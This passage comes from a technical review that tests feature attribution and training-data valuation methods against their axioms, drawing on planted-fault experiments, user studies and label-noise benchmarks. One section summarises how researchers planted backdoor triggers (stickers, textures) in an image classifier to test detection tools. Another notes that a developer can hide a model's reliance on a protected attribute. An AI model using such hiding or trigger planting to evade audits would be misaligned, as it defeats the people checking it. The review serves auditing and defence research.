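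Idahl and colleagues argue that a planted fault should make the model give correct answers for the wrong reasons, because ordinary accuracy tests will catch wrong answers. The fault should also look natural. Earlier researchers had inserted the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones, and anyone who read a few of the garbled sentences could spot the pattern without an explanation.

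A model can be highly accurate without using a planted signal. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. Anyone who assumed it used both would have penalised a method for correctly highlighting only the edge.

A method's failure on a planted fault is more informative than its success, because experimenters usually make the task easier than real auditing. They plant strong signals and explain inputs that contain them. An auditor who picked review sentences at random would encounter the "movie" shortcut less than once in thirty tries.

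### Randomising a network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from the simpler known answer that a network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and a randomised copy, the map cannot help anyone debug what the network learned. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an object-recognition network, block by block from output to input, and compared each method's maps with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

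Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps produced by the plain gradient and by Grad-CAM, which weights the coarse feature maps in the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model.

Guided backpropagation violates all six axioms, but most of those violations do not predict this failure. Implementation invariance requires equal functions to get equal scores, whereas the test measures whether different functions get different scores. Completeness would force the total score to change with the output, but the experimenters rescaled every map to lie between −1 and 1, which hides the total.

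Linearity does predict it. Suppose the top layer computes w₁h₁(x) + … + wₘhₘ(x), where each h is the output of a ReLU unit below. A linear method's scores are w₁A(h₁) + … + wₘA(hₘ). If the experimenter redraws the weights at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, the terms cancel on average, and the signed map should stop resembling the original. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at each ReLU, so it replaces every negative weight in this sum with zero. The remaining terms do not cancel, and the average map is proportional to A(h₁) + … + A(hₘ) regardless of what the top layer had learned.

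However, a method can violate linearity and still pass. Grad-CAM violates linearity by setting the negative parts of its final map to zero, and it also violates completeness and implementation invariance. It passed because it keeps the signs of the gradients until the last step.

IG and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signed rankings of pixels lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, as linearity predicts. But the outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible, and rankings by absolute size stayed similar. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are noise. The curves for IG and gradient times input coincided on several measures, although only IG satisfies completeness and sensitivity. (For a linear model, the paper gives IG's scores as half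 of weight times distance from the baseline. The factor of one half is a slip, and completeness would fail if it were right.)

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit. With IG and gradient times input, many scores changed sign but the digit stayed visible. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

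*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the weight test depend on the data. It instead puts two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The right answer is the object that determines the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this test, and the paper finds no reason in the results to prefer either. A method can therefore be insensitive to randomizing the top layers and still find the right object in a trained network.

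Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a new image classifier, finds that its maps change a lot, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion does not follow, because passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A method that scored pixels with a scrambled copy of the weights would also pass.

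### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four bugs. The clearest comparison comes from the spurious background bug, for which they pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The experimenters then compared each method's map with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

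| Method | Axioms it breaks | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| IG | None | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input | Completeness, sensitivity, linearity | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | Completeness, sensitivity | 0.63 |
| Gradient | Completeness, sensitivity, linearity | 0.62 |
| LIME | Completeness, sensitivity, sometimes others | 0.59 |
| Kernel SHAP | None in its exact form | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | All six | 0.58 |

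The two gradient entries break linearity because the study took absolute values. The standard errors lie between 0.01 and 0.04, so many of the gaps are small by comparison. Kernel SHAP, a sampling estimate of the Shapley value, tied with guided backpropagation, although the exact Shapley value satisfies every axiom and guided backpropagation satisfies none. Gradient times input satisfies three fewer axioms than IG but scored only 0.01 lower. Changing IG's baseline made more difference, since a version that averages over baselines from the training data scored 0.63.

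The scores also depended on the choice of ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues tried a second one, which weighted the background by the method's own scores for a picture of the background alone. Matches with this map ranged from 0.78 for Kernel SHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added and had scored 0.075 against the first map. Because the second map is partly a method's own output, a method can score well by being consistent, and the comparison can't reveal an error that the method makes both times.

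For the second bug, they flipped 10 per cent of the training labels. They compared the map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a network trained on the correct label, and found similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. They concluded that the maps might not help anyone find labelling errors. The known answer is weaker here, though, because the experimenters knew that the label was wrong but not how the network had memorised it. The network may have used the same parts of the bird with either label.

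The test for the third bug repeated the randomisation test on another network, VGG-16. Guided backpropagation again ignored the upper layers, and so did several related methods that mostly add up positive contributions, including one variant of LRP. Idahl and colleagues point out that a network with this bug makes wrong predictions, so anyone who monitors its accuracy will notice the problem without needing an explanation.

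The fourth bug was an input of the wrong kind, such as a picture of a shirt given to a network trained on digits. The experimenters compared the digit network's map for that input with the map from a network trained on clothing. For the gradient, gradient times input and IG, the maps looked alike, with similarities of about 0.7, but the pixel rankings were uncorrelated. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.81 and the rankings had a correlation of 0.51. We would expect this kind of failure from a method that is insensitive to the model, but the correlation fell to 0.08 when the second network was the one trained on birds and dogs.

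### What testers did with the maps

The same study asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. One model was sound. Another had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles. The mean ratings for these two models were:

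| Method | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| IG | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Testers with gradient or SmoothGrad maps clearly preferred the sound model, while those with IG maps rated the faulty model slightly higher. For each model, the ratings with IG differed significantly from those with the other two methods, which did not differ significantly from each other. IG, the one method that satisfies all six axioms, was the least helpful on this task.

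Something other than completeness and sensitivity may explain the result. The study's IG used a black baseline, which forces the score of any black pixel to zero. One of the ten breeds was the Newfoundland, which is often black. IG maps also let the picture show through, which may make it harder to see what the network relied on. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show how much the gradient and SmoothGrad helped. When the model had been trained on shuffled labels, had a random top layer or was given unfamiliar breeds, the testers relied mainly on its wrong predictions and seldom on the maps.

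### Faults the tester does not know about

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can look for the tag on the map, but auditors often don't know what to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, linking each signal to one class. A model counted as relying on the signal if adding it to pictures from other classes changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85 per cent of the time. With a clean model, the prediction changed this way less than 10 per cent of the time.

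The table gives results for the tag, averaged over the three kinds of picture. Each match compares a method's map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The last column is the difference before rounding.

| Method | Axioms it breaks | Match when the model uses the tag | Match when it ignores the tag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Completeness, sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
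| SmoothGrad | Completeness, sensitivity | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| IG | None | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | All six | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also produced the most false alarms, highlighting the tag in models that ignored it. An edge detector would do the same, because a tag has sharp edges, but guided backpropagation was not merely detecting edges. Its match with the ideal map also fell the most, on average, when the model ignored the tag, possibly because a network learns to recognise a tag partly in its lower layers, to which guided backpropagation does respond. Comparing the maps directly ranks the methods differently. For the same tagged pictures, guided backpropagation's maps from the two kinds of model were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.70, against 0.52 to 0.55 for the other methods.

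On average, IG's match with the ideal map separated the models better than the gradient's or SmoothGrad's did, mostly because of the hand X-rays. On the knee X-rays, the gradient did slightly better than IG. For the dog photographs, no method's match differed by more than 0.07 between models that used the tag and models that ignored it. The ranking of the methods therefore does not follow the axioms. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to highlight.

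The researchers imitated an auditor who doesn't know about the tag by running each method on pictures without it. They then compared the maps from models that relied on the tag with those from clean models. More similar maps give an auditor less warning. The average similarity was 0.68 for guided backpropagation and between 0.36 and 0.38 for the other methods. Guided backpropagation was also the least responsive to the model in the randomisation test. The paper's scale counts 0.36 as weak similarity, so the other methods' maps did change. But an auditor has no clean model for comparison, and maps from two clean models might differ just as much.

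A user study with 200 participants supports the same conclusion. Participants who did not know about the planted signals failed to reject the faulty models conclusively, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only TCAV users rejected the models. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes, so the six axioms do not apply to it. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method in the study, so the results cannot be used to compare axioms.

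In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that attribution maps may contain signs of faults that people cannot see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty models that relied on it and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They used 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to predict from an IG map whether a model was faulty, and tested it on the other 30 of each kind. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The classifier was 72 to 83 per cent accurate on one set of shapes, depending on the signal, and 99 to 100 per cent accurate on the other. On the second set, it did almost as well for pictures that contained no signal and did not belong to the class linked to it, where people would see nothing wrong.

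This is good evidence that IG maps carry information about the fault, but it provides little evidence about axioms because IG was the only attribution method tested. The classifier also learned from dozens of models with the same planted signal. Auditors don't have such a collection, and anyone who could build one would already know what to look for.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Adebayo and colleagues describe *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, a study by Zhou and colleagues that altered datasets to control how much a model depends on particular features. The study found attribution methods ineffective for signals that are not visible. Zhang and colleagues object that in tests of this kind a trained network may still use something other than the intended feature, so they set the weights by hand.

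Their main network identifies the most common foreground colour in a picture by detecting preset colours and counting their pixels. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. To detect a red value of N, it uses ReLU units whose combined output is 1 at N and 0 at every other whole number. Adding the outputs for red, green and blue, subtracting 2 and applying another ReLU gives 1 only if all three match. The experimenters therefore know exactly which pixels are relevant. A method passes if its F₁ score is at least 0.5. This score combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are highlighted.

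IG failed the test with a black baseline but passed with one that matched the background colour, which was slightly lighter. Both versions satisfy the same six axioms, so the axioms cannot explain the difference. IG's scores with the black baseline may still be correct. If a version of the network reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, changing the background from black to its true shade can affect the output. IG is then right to give the background some credit, even though the test does not measure that effect.

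Deep SHAP, the fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but failed when the test took the signs of the scores into account. It gave positive scores to some foreground pixels and negative scores to others of similar colour nearby. Because the network only counts pixels, two pixels of the same colour are interchangeable, and symmetry requires them to have equal scores. The earlier example of a product of three features showed that Deep SHAP violates symmetry, and this is the kind of failure that violation predicts.

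But this test cannot independently support symmetry, because Zhang and colleagues built the network so that every relevant pixel matters equally. They note that this design matches the sensitivity and symmetry axioms, so a method that satisfies those axioms starts with an advantage. The hand-built detectors are also unlike most trained networks. Each responds to a single value, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0 within two steps of a 256-step scale. The plain gradient is undefined at the peak, so the test would be a poor guide to how useful the gradient is on other networks.

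The network also supported Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that a model's output may change merely because an altered picture is unfamiliar. One faithfulness metric, insertion, adds pixels to a blank picture in order of their scores and measures how the output changes. When the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, insertion's ranking of methods correlated with their true ranking at 0.02, compared with 0.42 when it did not.

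### Triggers hidden in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A smiley-face sticker, for example, made the network classify any picture as a bullfrog about 96 per cent of the time. Other triggers were textures such as jellybeans, or everyday objects such as forks. To plant a sticker, they added it to one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed those pictures' labels.

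The experimenters tested 16 attribution methods on the easiest version of the task, in which each method explained 100 pictures that already contained a sticker. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and the sticker's true position. They also compared the results with an edge detector's and repeated the test on a second network.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one block of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes. The plain gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two methods that remove or shuffle features beat the edge detector by a modest margin on average. IG, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and guided backpropagation did not.

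The winning method breaks axioms that IG satisfies. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 5x₂ + x₄ on a row of four pixels, all equal to 1. The method sets two neighbouring pixels to zero at a time and gives each pixel the average change in output over the blocks that contain it. The scores are 6, 5.5, 3 and 1. They sum to 15.5, but setting all four pixels to zero changes the output by only 7, which violates completeness. The third pixel scores 3 although the model ignores it, which violates dummy. The first and fourth pixels are interchangeable in the model but score 6 and 1, which violates symmetry.

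Occlusion probably did well because the trigger was a block, so covering it removed the whole cause at once. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small or large features and with sets of features. The other results do not support the axioms either. The gradient, which lacks completeness and sensitivity, beat the edge detector on average, while IG did not. Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same kind of quantity, but only Shapley value sampling beat the edge detector, which suggests that estimation and settings mattered more than axioms.

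An auditor would rarely have pictures that contain the trigger, so the study also tested nine tools that don't need any. These tools generate pictures likely to set off a given answer. The study showed the generated pictures to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. People did much better than that with the best tools, but no tool raised their average success rate above half, and none worked for the textures. The six axioms can't be used to choose among these tools, because the tools do not score input features.

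Casper and colleagues caution that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find. The everyday objects were weaker triggers, changing the network's answer in only 31 to 43 per cent of test pictures. The trained image networks in these experiments, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, are about a decade old, so the rankings may not hold for current models.

### Reliance on protected attributes

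The faults in these experiments were backgrounds, tags, stripes, blurs, wrong labels and triggers. None of the experimenters trained a model to rely on race, sex or another protected attribute and then compared how well attribution methods revealed it. The nearest case with a known answer is the earlier bank model that ignores the postcode. Marginal Shapley values gave the postcode a score of zero, but conditional Shapley values did not.

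The dummy axiom is directly useful in that example. If an exact method satisfies dummy, a non-zero score for sex proves that the model uses the column for sex. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the column, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Here too, an auditor who can run the model would do better to change the entry directly.

Proxies are harder to detect, because the auditor may not know which features stand in for the protected one. People with attribution maps did badly at a similar task, searching for an unknown spurious signal. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers relied on skin tone, but a map that highlights a face in a photograph cannot show whether the network responded to skin tone, age or expression. A developer can also hide a model's use of a protected attribute from attribution methods, so unremarkable scores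 are weak evidence that a model is fair.

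## Experiments on finding mislabelled training data

A loan model may fail because some of its training records are mislabelled, such as a repaid loan recorded as a default. Attribution maps did little to reveal labelling errors in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Data valuation scores each training example, instead of each input feature, by its contribution to the model's performance. Several of its best-known methods satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry but differ on completeness, so comparing them is close to a direct test of that axiom.

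### Shapley values for training examples

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, treat the training examples as players. The value function v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, usually its accuracy on held-out cases. Let Δⱼ(i) be the average change in performance when example i joins a group of j − 1 others. With n examples, the Data Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n) × [Δ₁(i) + Δ₂(i) + … + Δₙ(i)]

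This is the usual Shapley formula, rearranged by group size.

Suppose a bank has three loan records. A and B are labelled correctly, and C is mislabelled. The bank trains a separate model on each combination of records and measures each model's accuracy in percentage points above guessing.

| Training records | Points above guessing |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 30 |
| C alone | −20 |
| A and B | 40 |
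| A and C, or B and C | 20 |
| All three | 37 |

Record C lowers accuracy by 20 on its own, by 10 when added to one correct record and by 3 when added to both. Its Data Shapley value is the average of these changes, −11. Record A raises accuracy by 30 on its own, by 25 on average when added to one other record and by 17 when added to both, so its value is 24. Record B has the same value. The three values sum to 37, the total change in accuracy from all three records, as completeness requires. Someone who checks the records from the lowest value upwards will start with C.

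Ghorbani and Zou tried this order of inspection on three datasets after deliberately mislabelling 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 photographs of flowers and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. Data Shapley found the errors with the fewest inspections. They compared it with leave-one-out, which scores an example by Δₙ(i), the drop in performance when only that example is removed from the full dataset. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers but hardly better than a random order on the other two datasets.

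The paper also includes an experiment that is close to a test of bias detection. The researchers valued the training photographs of a model that classifies faces by gender, removed those with negative values and gave more weight to the most valuable ones. Accuracy on a test set balanced by sex and skin colour rose from 84.1 to 91.5 per cent. All the photographs with negative values showed men, who were over-represented in the training data. The researchers tried no other valuation method in this experiment, so it provides no evidence about axioms.

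Ghorbani and Zou justify their formula by dummy, symmetry and linearity. Shapley's uniqueness theorem also needs completeness, so they are wrong to claim that these three properties determine the formula up to a constant. They are also wrong to claim that leave-one-out fails to meet the three, since it violates only completeness. The comparison on emails, flowers and clothing might therefore look like evidence for completeness.

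### Dropping completeness and changing the weights

*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) argues that completeness is not essential in machine learning. Doubling every Data Shapley value breaks the axiom, but an inspector would still check the examples in the same order. Methods that satisfy the other three axioms are called semivalues. Once the scale of the scores is fixed, each semivalue is a weighted average of Δ₁, …, Δₙ. Data Shapley weights these terms equally, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on Δₙ.

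Beta Shapley uses two numbers to set how much weight it gives to groups of training records of different sizes. Beta(1,1) is Data Shapley, Beta(16,1) gives more weight to small groups, and Beta(1,16) gives more weight to large ones. The Banzhaf value weights every group equally.

| Method | Weights on Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ | Value of A and of B | Value of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 29.4 | −18.8 | 40 |
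| Data Shapley | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 24 | −11 | 37 |
| Banzhaf | ¼, ½, ¼ | 24.25 | −10.75 | 37.75 |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 17.9 | −3.8 | 32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 17 | −3 | 31 |

Every method ranks C last, but the gap between correct and mislabelled records is widest for the method that favours small groups. Kwon and Zou found the same pattern in real data. In four datasets, they could no longer tell correct from mislabelled examples in groups of more than about 150 out of 200. One more example hardly changes a model that already has plenty, so the useful signal shrinks as the group grows, and random variation soon hides it. Weighting all group sizes equally therefore mixes informative terms with terms that are mostly noise.

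They then flipped 10 per cent of the labels in each of 15 datasets, trained logistic regression models and used the values to flag suspect examples. The F₁ score here measures how well the flagged examples match the mislabelled ones.

| Method | Group sizes it favours | Completeness | Average F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | Very small | No | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | Small | No | 0.451 |
| Δ₂ only | One other example | No | 0.442 |
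| Data Shapley | None | Yes | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | Large | No | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | Very large | No | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out | All other examples | No | 0.178 |

Of the six methods that violate completeness, three beat Data Shapley and three did much worse. Leave-one-out did about as well as flagging every example, which would score 0.18. Performance varied with the methods' weights, and whether a method satisfied completeness did not by itself predict how well it did.

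The completeness axiom is hard to separate fully from the weights, because Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total for every value function must be identical. Requiring the scores to sum to the full performance therefore forces equal weights. Dropping completeness lets a designer choose other weights, which may be better or worse. But doubling the scores isolates the axiom, because it breaks completeness without changing which errors an inspector finds or anything else that matters to the inspector.

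The best weights also depend on the task. When Kwon and Zou removed the least valuable examples from the full dataset and retrained the model, Data Shapley did slightly better than the versions that favour small groups. They suggest that large groups matter more here because the removals start from the full dataset.

### Noise from training itself

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) also drops completeness but addresses a different source of noise. Random choices during training can make two neural networks trained on the same data differ in accuracy. Wang and Jia valued 20 photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in those choices. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

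They prove that, among semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise in the performance scores before two clearly different examples can swap places. With 20 examples, their formulas give it about 39 times the tolerance of Data Shapley. Data Shapley gives each very small or very large group a heavy weight because there are few of them, so noise in a handful of scores can reverse a ranking. The Banzhaf value avoids this by weighting all groups equally.

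Most possible groups contain about half the data, so weighting all groups equally puts most of the weight on groups of about that size. Kwon and Zou's results instead support giving more weight to much smaller groups. Both papers recommend dropping completeness, but they recommend different weights.

Wang and Jia compared the methods on 13 datasets with 10 per cent of labels flipped, this time using neural networks. They flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the examples, so random scores would give an F₁ of about 0.10. They describe Banzhaf as the best overall. It beat Data Shapley on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on four, but its losses were by wider margins than its wins. Averaged over all 13 datasets, Data Shapley scored 0.348, Banzhaf 0.329 and leave-one-out 0.119.

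On the nine smaller datasets, where running Beta Shapley was also feasible, the averages were 0.443 for Data Shapley, 0.424 for Beta(4,1), 0.389 for Banzhaf and 0.376 for Beta(16,1). Data Shapley, the only one of the four that satisfies completeness, came first, and Beta(16,1), which won Kwon and Zou's experiment, came last. Many of the individual scores have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.08, so the order is uncertain. On the four larger datasets, Banzhaf led Data Shapley by 0.194 to 0.135. Neither keeping completeness nor dropping it gives a consistent advantage across the two studies.

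### When the values are no better than chance

Developers also use Data Shapley to choose which examples to train on, usually by keeping those with the highest values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this can be no better than guessing. They adapt the hypothesis test that Bilodeau and colleagues used for feature attributions. In their version, someone who sees only the Shapley values must decide which of two sets of training data gives the better model. If the value function could be anything, the worst-case true-positive and true-negative rates of any decision rule sum to at most 1.

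Their example has three hospitals that pool data on three diseases, and performance is the share of diseases that the data cover. In the first case, each hospital has data on a different disease. In the second, hospitals 1 and 2 have the same data on diseases A and B, and hospital 3 has data on disease C. Every hospital's Shapley value is ⅓ in both cases. Any two hospitals cover two diseases in the first case, but in the second, hospitals 1 and 3 cover all three while hospitals 1 and 2 cover only two. A developer who can afford data from only two hospitals could not learn this from the Shapley values.

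Giving up completeness does not solve the problem. Banzhaf values are also ⅓ for every hospital in both cases. Leave-one-out gives the hospitals scores of 0, 0 and ⅓ in the second case, which points to hospital 3, but Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to both methods, so leave-one-out fails in other cases. Their proof relies on the fact that n scores cannot record the performance of 2ⁿ − 1 groups, not on completeness as Bilodeau and colleagues' proof does.

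The theorem allows value functions that no learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove a positive result for data with bad examples. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the group, then every clean example has at least as high a Data Shapley value as every bad one. Under the same condition, keeping as many top-valued examples as there are clean ones gives the best possible set of that size. The ranking part of the proof needs only non-negative weights, not completeness, so it also holds for Beta Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out.

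Their experiments match this account. On clean data, logistic regression models trained on the examples with the highest Data Shapley values did about as well as models trained on random subsets, and sometimes worse. When the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, Data Shapley's choices matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. Finding mislabelled examples is therefore a favourable case for Data Shapley, and success there is weak evidence that it chooses well among good examples.

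Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, blame the way developers add the values up. The top-valued examples may all help with the same test cases and leave others uncovered. The researchers instead compute Shapley values for each test case separately and combine them with diminishing returns, so that more help with a case already covered counts for less. A plain average would give the same values as Data Shapley, because of linearity. The new rule beat Data Shapley, influence functions and random choice in tests that included fine-tuning BERT and Llama-2-7B, and it also improved selection with Banzhaf values. The gain came from combining the values non-linearly, and the values for each test case still satisfy Shapley's axioms.

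### Benchmarks and simpler detectors

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 methods on data with 5 to 20 per cent of labels flipped. Data-OOB clearly performed best. It trains many models on random samples of the data and checks how well each example's label is predicted by the models that did not see that example. On one dataset with 20 per cent noise, it had an F₁ of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the runner-up and 0.29 for random values. Data-OOB does not average an example's contributions to groups, so Shapley's axioms played no part in its design.

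Data Shapley and Beta Shapley did better than random values, while Banzhaf, leave-one-out and influence functions did not. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a training example had slightly more weight, and researchers often use them to approximate leave-one-out. However, the methods had different computing budgets. Jiang and colleagues limited Banzhaf to 1,000 trained models, whereas Data Shapley used at least 300 random orderings, each requiring many trained models.

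The benchmark also shows how much the value function matters. Volume-based Shapley uses a value function that measures how diverse the data are and ignores the labels. It found mislabelled examples no better than random values did. No choice of axioms could have corrected this, because a wrong label does not change the value that the method divides up.

Kwon and Zou had already found that a simpler detector, based on a model's uncertainty about each label, was competitive. It averaged 0.42 on their 15 datasets, slightly above Data Shapley and below Beta(16,1). No method in OpenDataVal was best at every task. Data-OOB was often worse than random at identifying the most helpful examples, and the method that was best at finding corrupted features was close to random at finding wrong labels.

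### Training data for language models

The original Data Shapley needs far too many training runs for a large language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduced a version that estimates each example's contribution from the gradients during a single run. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that this version requires the validation data before training starts. An auditor who discovers a new kind of fault in a finished model would therefore have to repeat the training run to trace it.

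Some recent work still defends the axioms. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values whole datasets of human preferences and uses the four axioms to justify its approach. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) recommends Shapley values for dividing payment among suppliers of training data. Completeness is useful for dividing payment because it ensures that the suppliers' shares add up to the total value, but looking for errors doesn't involve dividing a total.

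Diehl and Wilson (2025) object to all semivalue methods in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. They argue that small, reasonable changes to the performance measure can shift the values substantially, and that people can exploit this with little effort to move value from some examples to others. The axioms don't specify which performance measure to use, just as they don't specify the baseline for a feature attribution.

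Much of the work on language models uses influence functions instead, and they do not reliably beat simple text matching. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites some benchmarks in which BM25, a standard search formula that compares words, outperforms gradient-based methods and others in which it does worse. It also cites a study of text classification in which simple similarity measures did as well as influence functions. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the highest-scoring examples had the property being investigated. An example could score highly because it shares some other feature with the query, so an auditor who traced a harmful answer this way might remove the wrong data.

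## Studies of people using explanations

An inspector can use a ranked list of suspect training records by starting at the top. A heat map or a bar chart of feature scores is harder to use, because the inspector has to work out what it implies about the model. People can also miss information in a heat map. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, for example, detected faults from IG maps in which a person would see nothing wrong.

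To measure whether an explanation helps people, *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) recommends giving everyone the same task and the model's output, then randomly choosing who also sees the explanation. In an early study of SHAP, five anaesthetists were better at detecting the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than when they had neither. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that the study had no condition with the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

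### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to learn how image classifiers behave. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps, which could have given the answers away. Everyone did this three times. One comparison group never saw maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, made without the classifier, in case any map makes people pay more attention.

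Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second told apart leaves from two plant families that are hard to distinguish by shape. The third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. In the two animal tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so people who simply named the correct animal would score 50 per cent.

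The table gives each group's accuracy relative to the group without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Method | Axioms it breaks | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Completeness, linearity, implementation invariance, possibly others | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Completeness | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
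| SmoothGrad | Completeness, sensitivity | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| IG | None | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | Completeness, sensitivity, linearity | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | Completeness, sensitivity, linearity | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | Not applicable | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the entry for occlusion, each block of the picture counts as one feature because the blocks did not overlap in this study. The two gradient methods break linearity because the paper's formulas use the absolute value of the gradient.

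Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one with a significant benefit on both tasks where maps helped. It raised average accuracy from 61.6 to 74.0 per cent on the huskies and wolves, and from 75.2 to 85.0 per cent on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM could also be called the most useful, since its average score over the two tasks where maps helped was 1.22, against 1.17 for SmoothGrad.

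The researchers suggest that the best method depends on the size of the feature the classifier relies on. Grad-CAM and occlusion highlight large areas, which works for a snowy background but not for the veins or edges of a leaf. The plain gradient produces scattered dots, which make a large area hard to recognise.

### What SmoothGrad's success implies

SmoothGrad violates completeness and sensitivity, yet it helped people understand classifiers, including one with a planted bias. A method can therefore be useful without satisfying these axioms. People testing dog-breed classifiers in Adebayo and colleagues' debugging study also did better with SmoothGrad than with IG.

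It is much harder to conclude that completeness has no value. Each group had about 30 people, who each made 21 predictions. Even if everyone were equally skilled, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on the husky task. SmoothGrad led IG by only 2.9 points on that task and by 1.6 points on the leaves. The significance tests compared each method with no maps, but did not compare SmoothGrad with IG.

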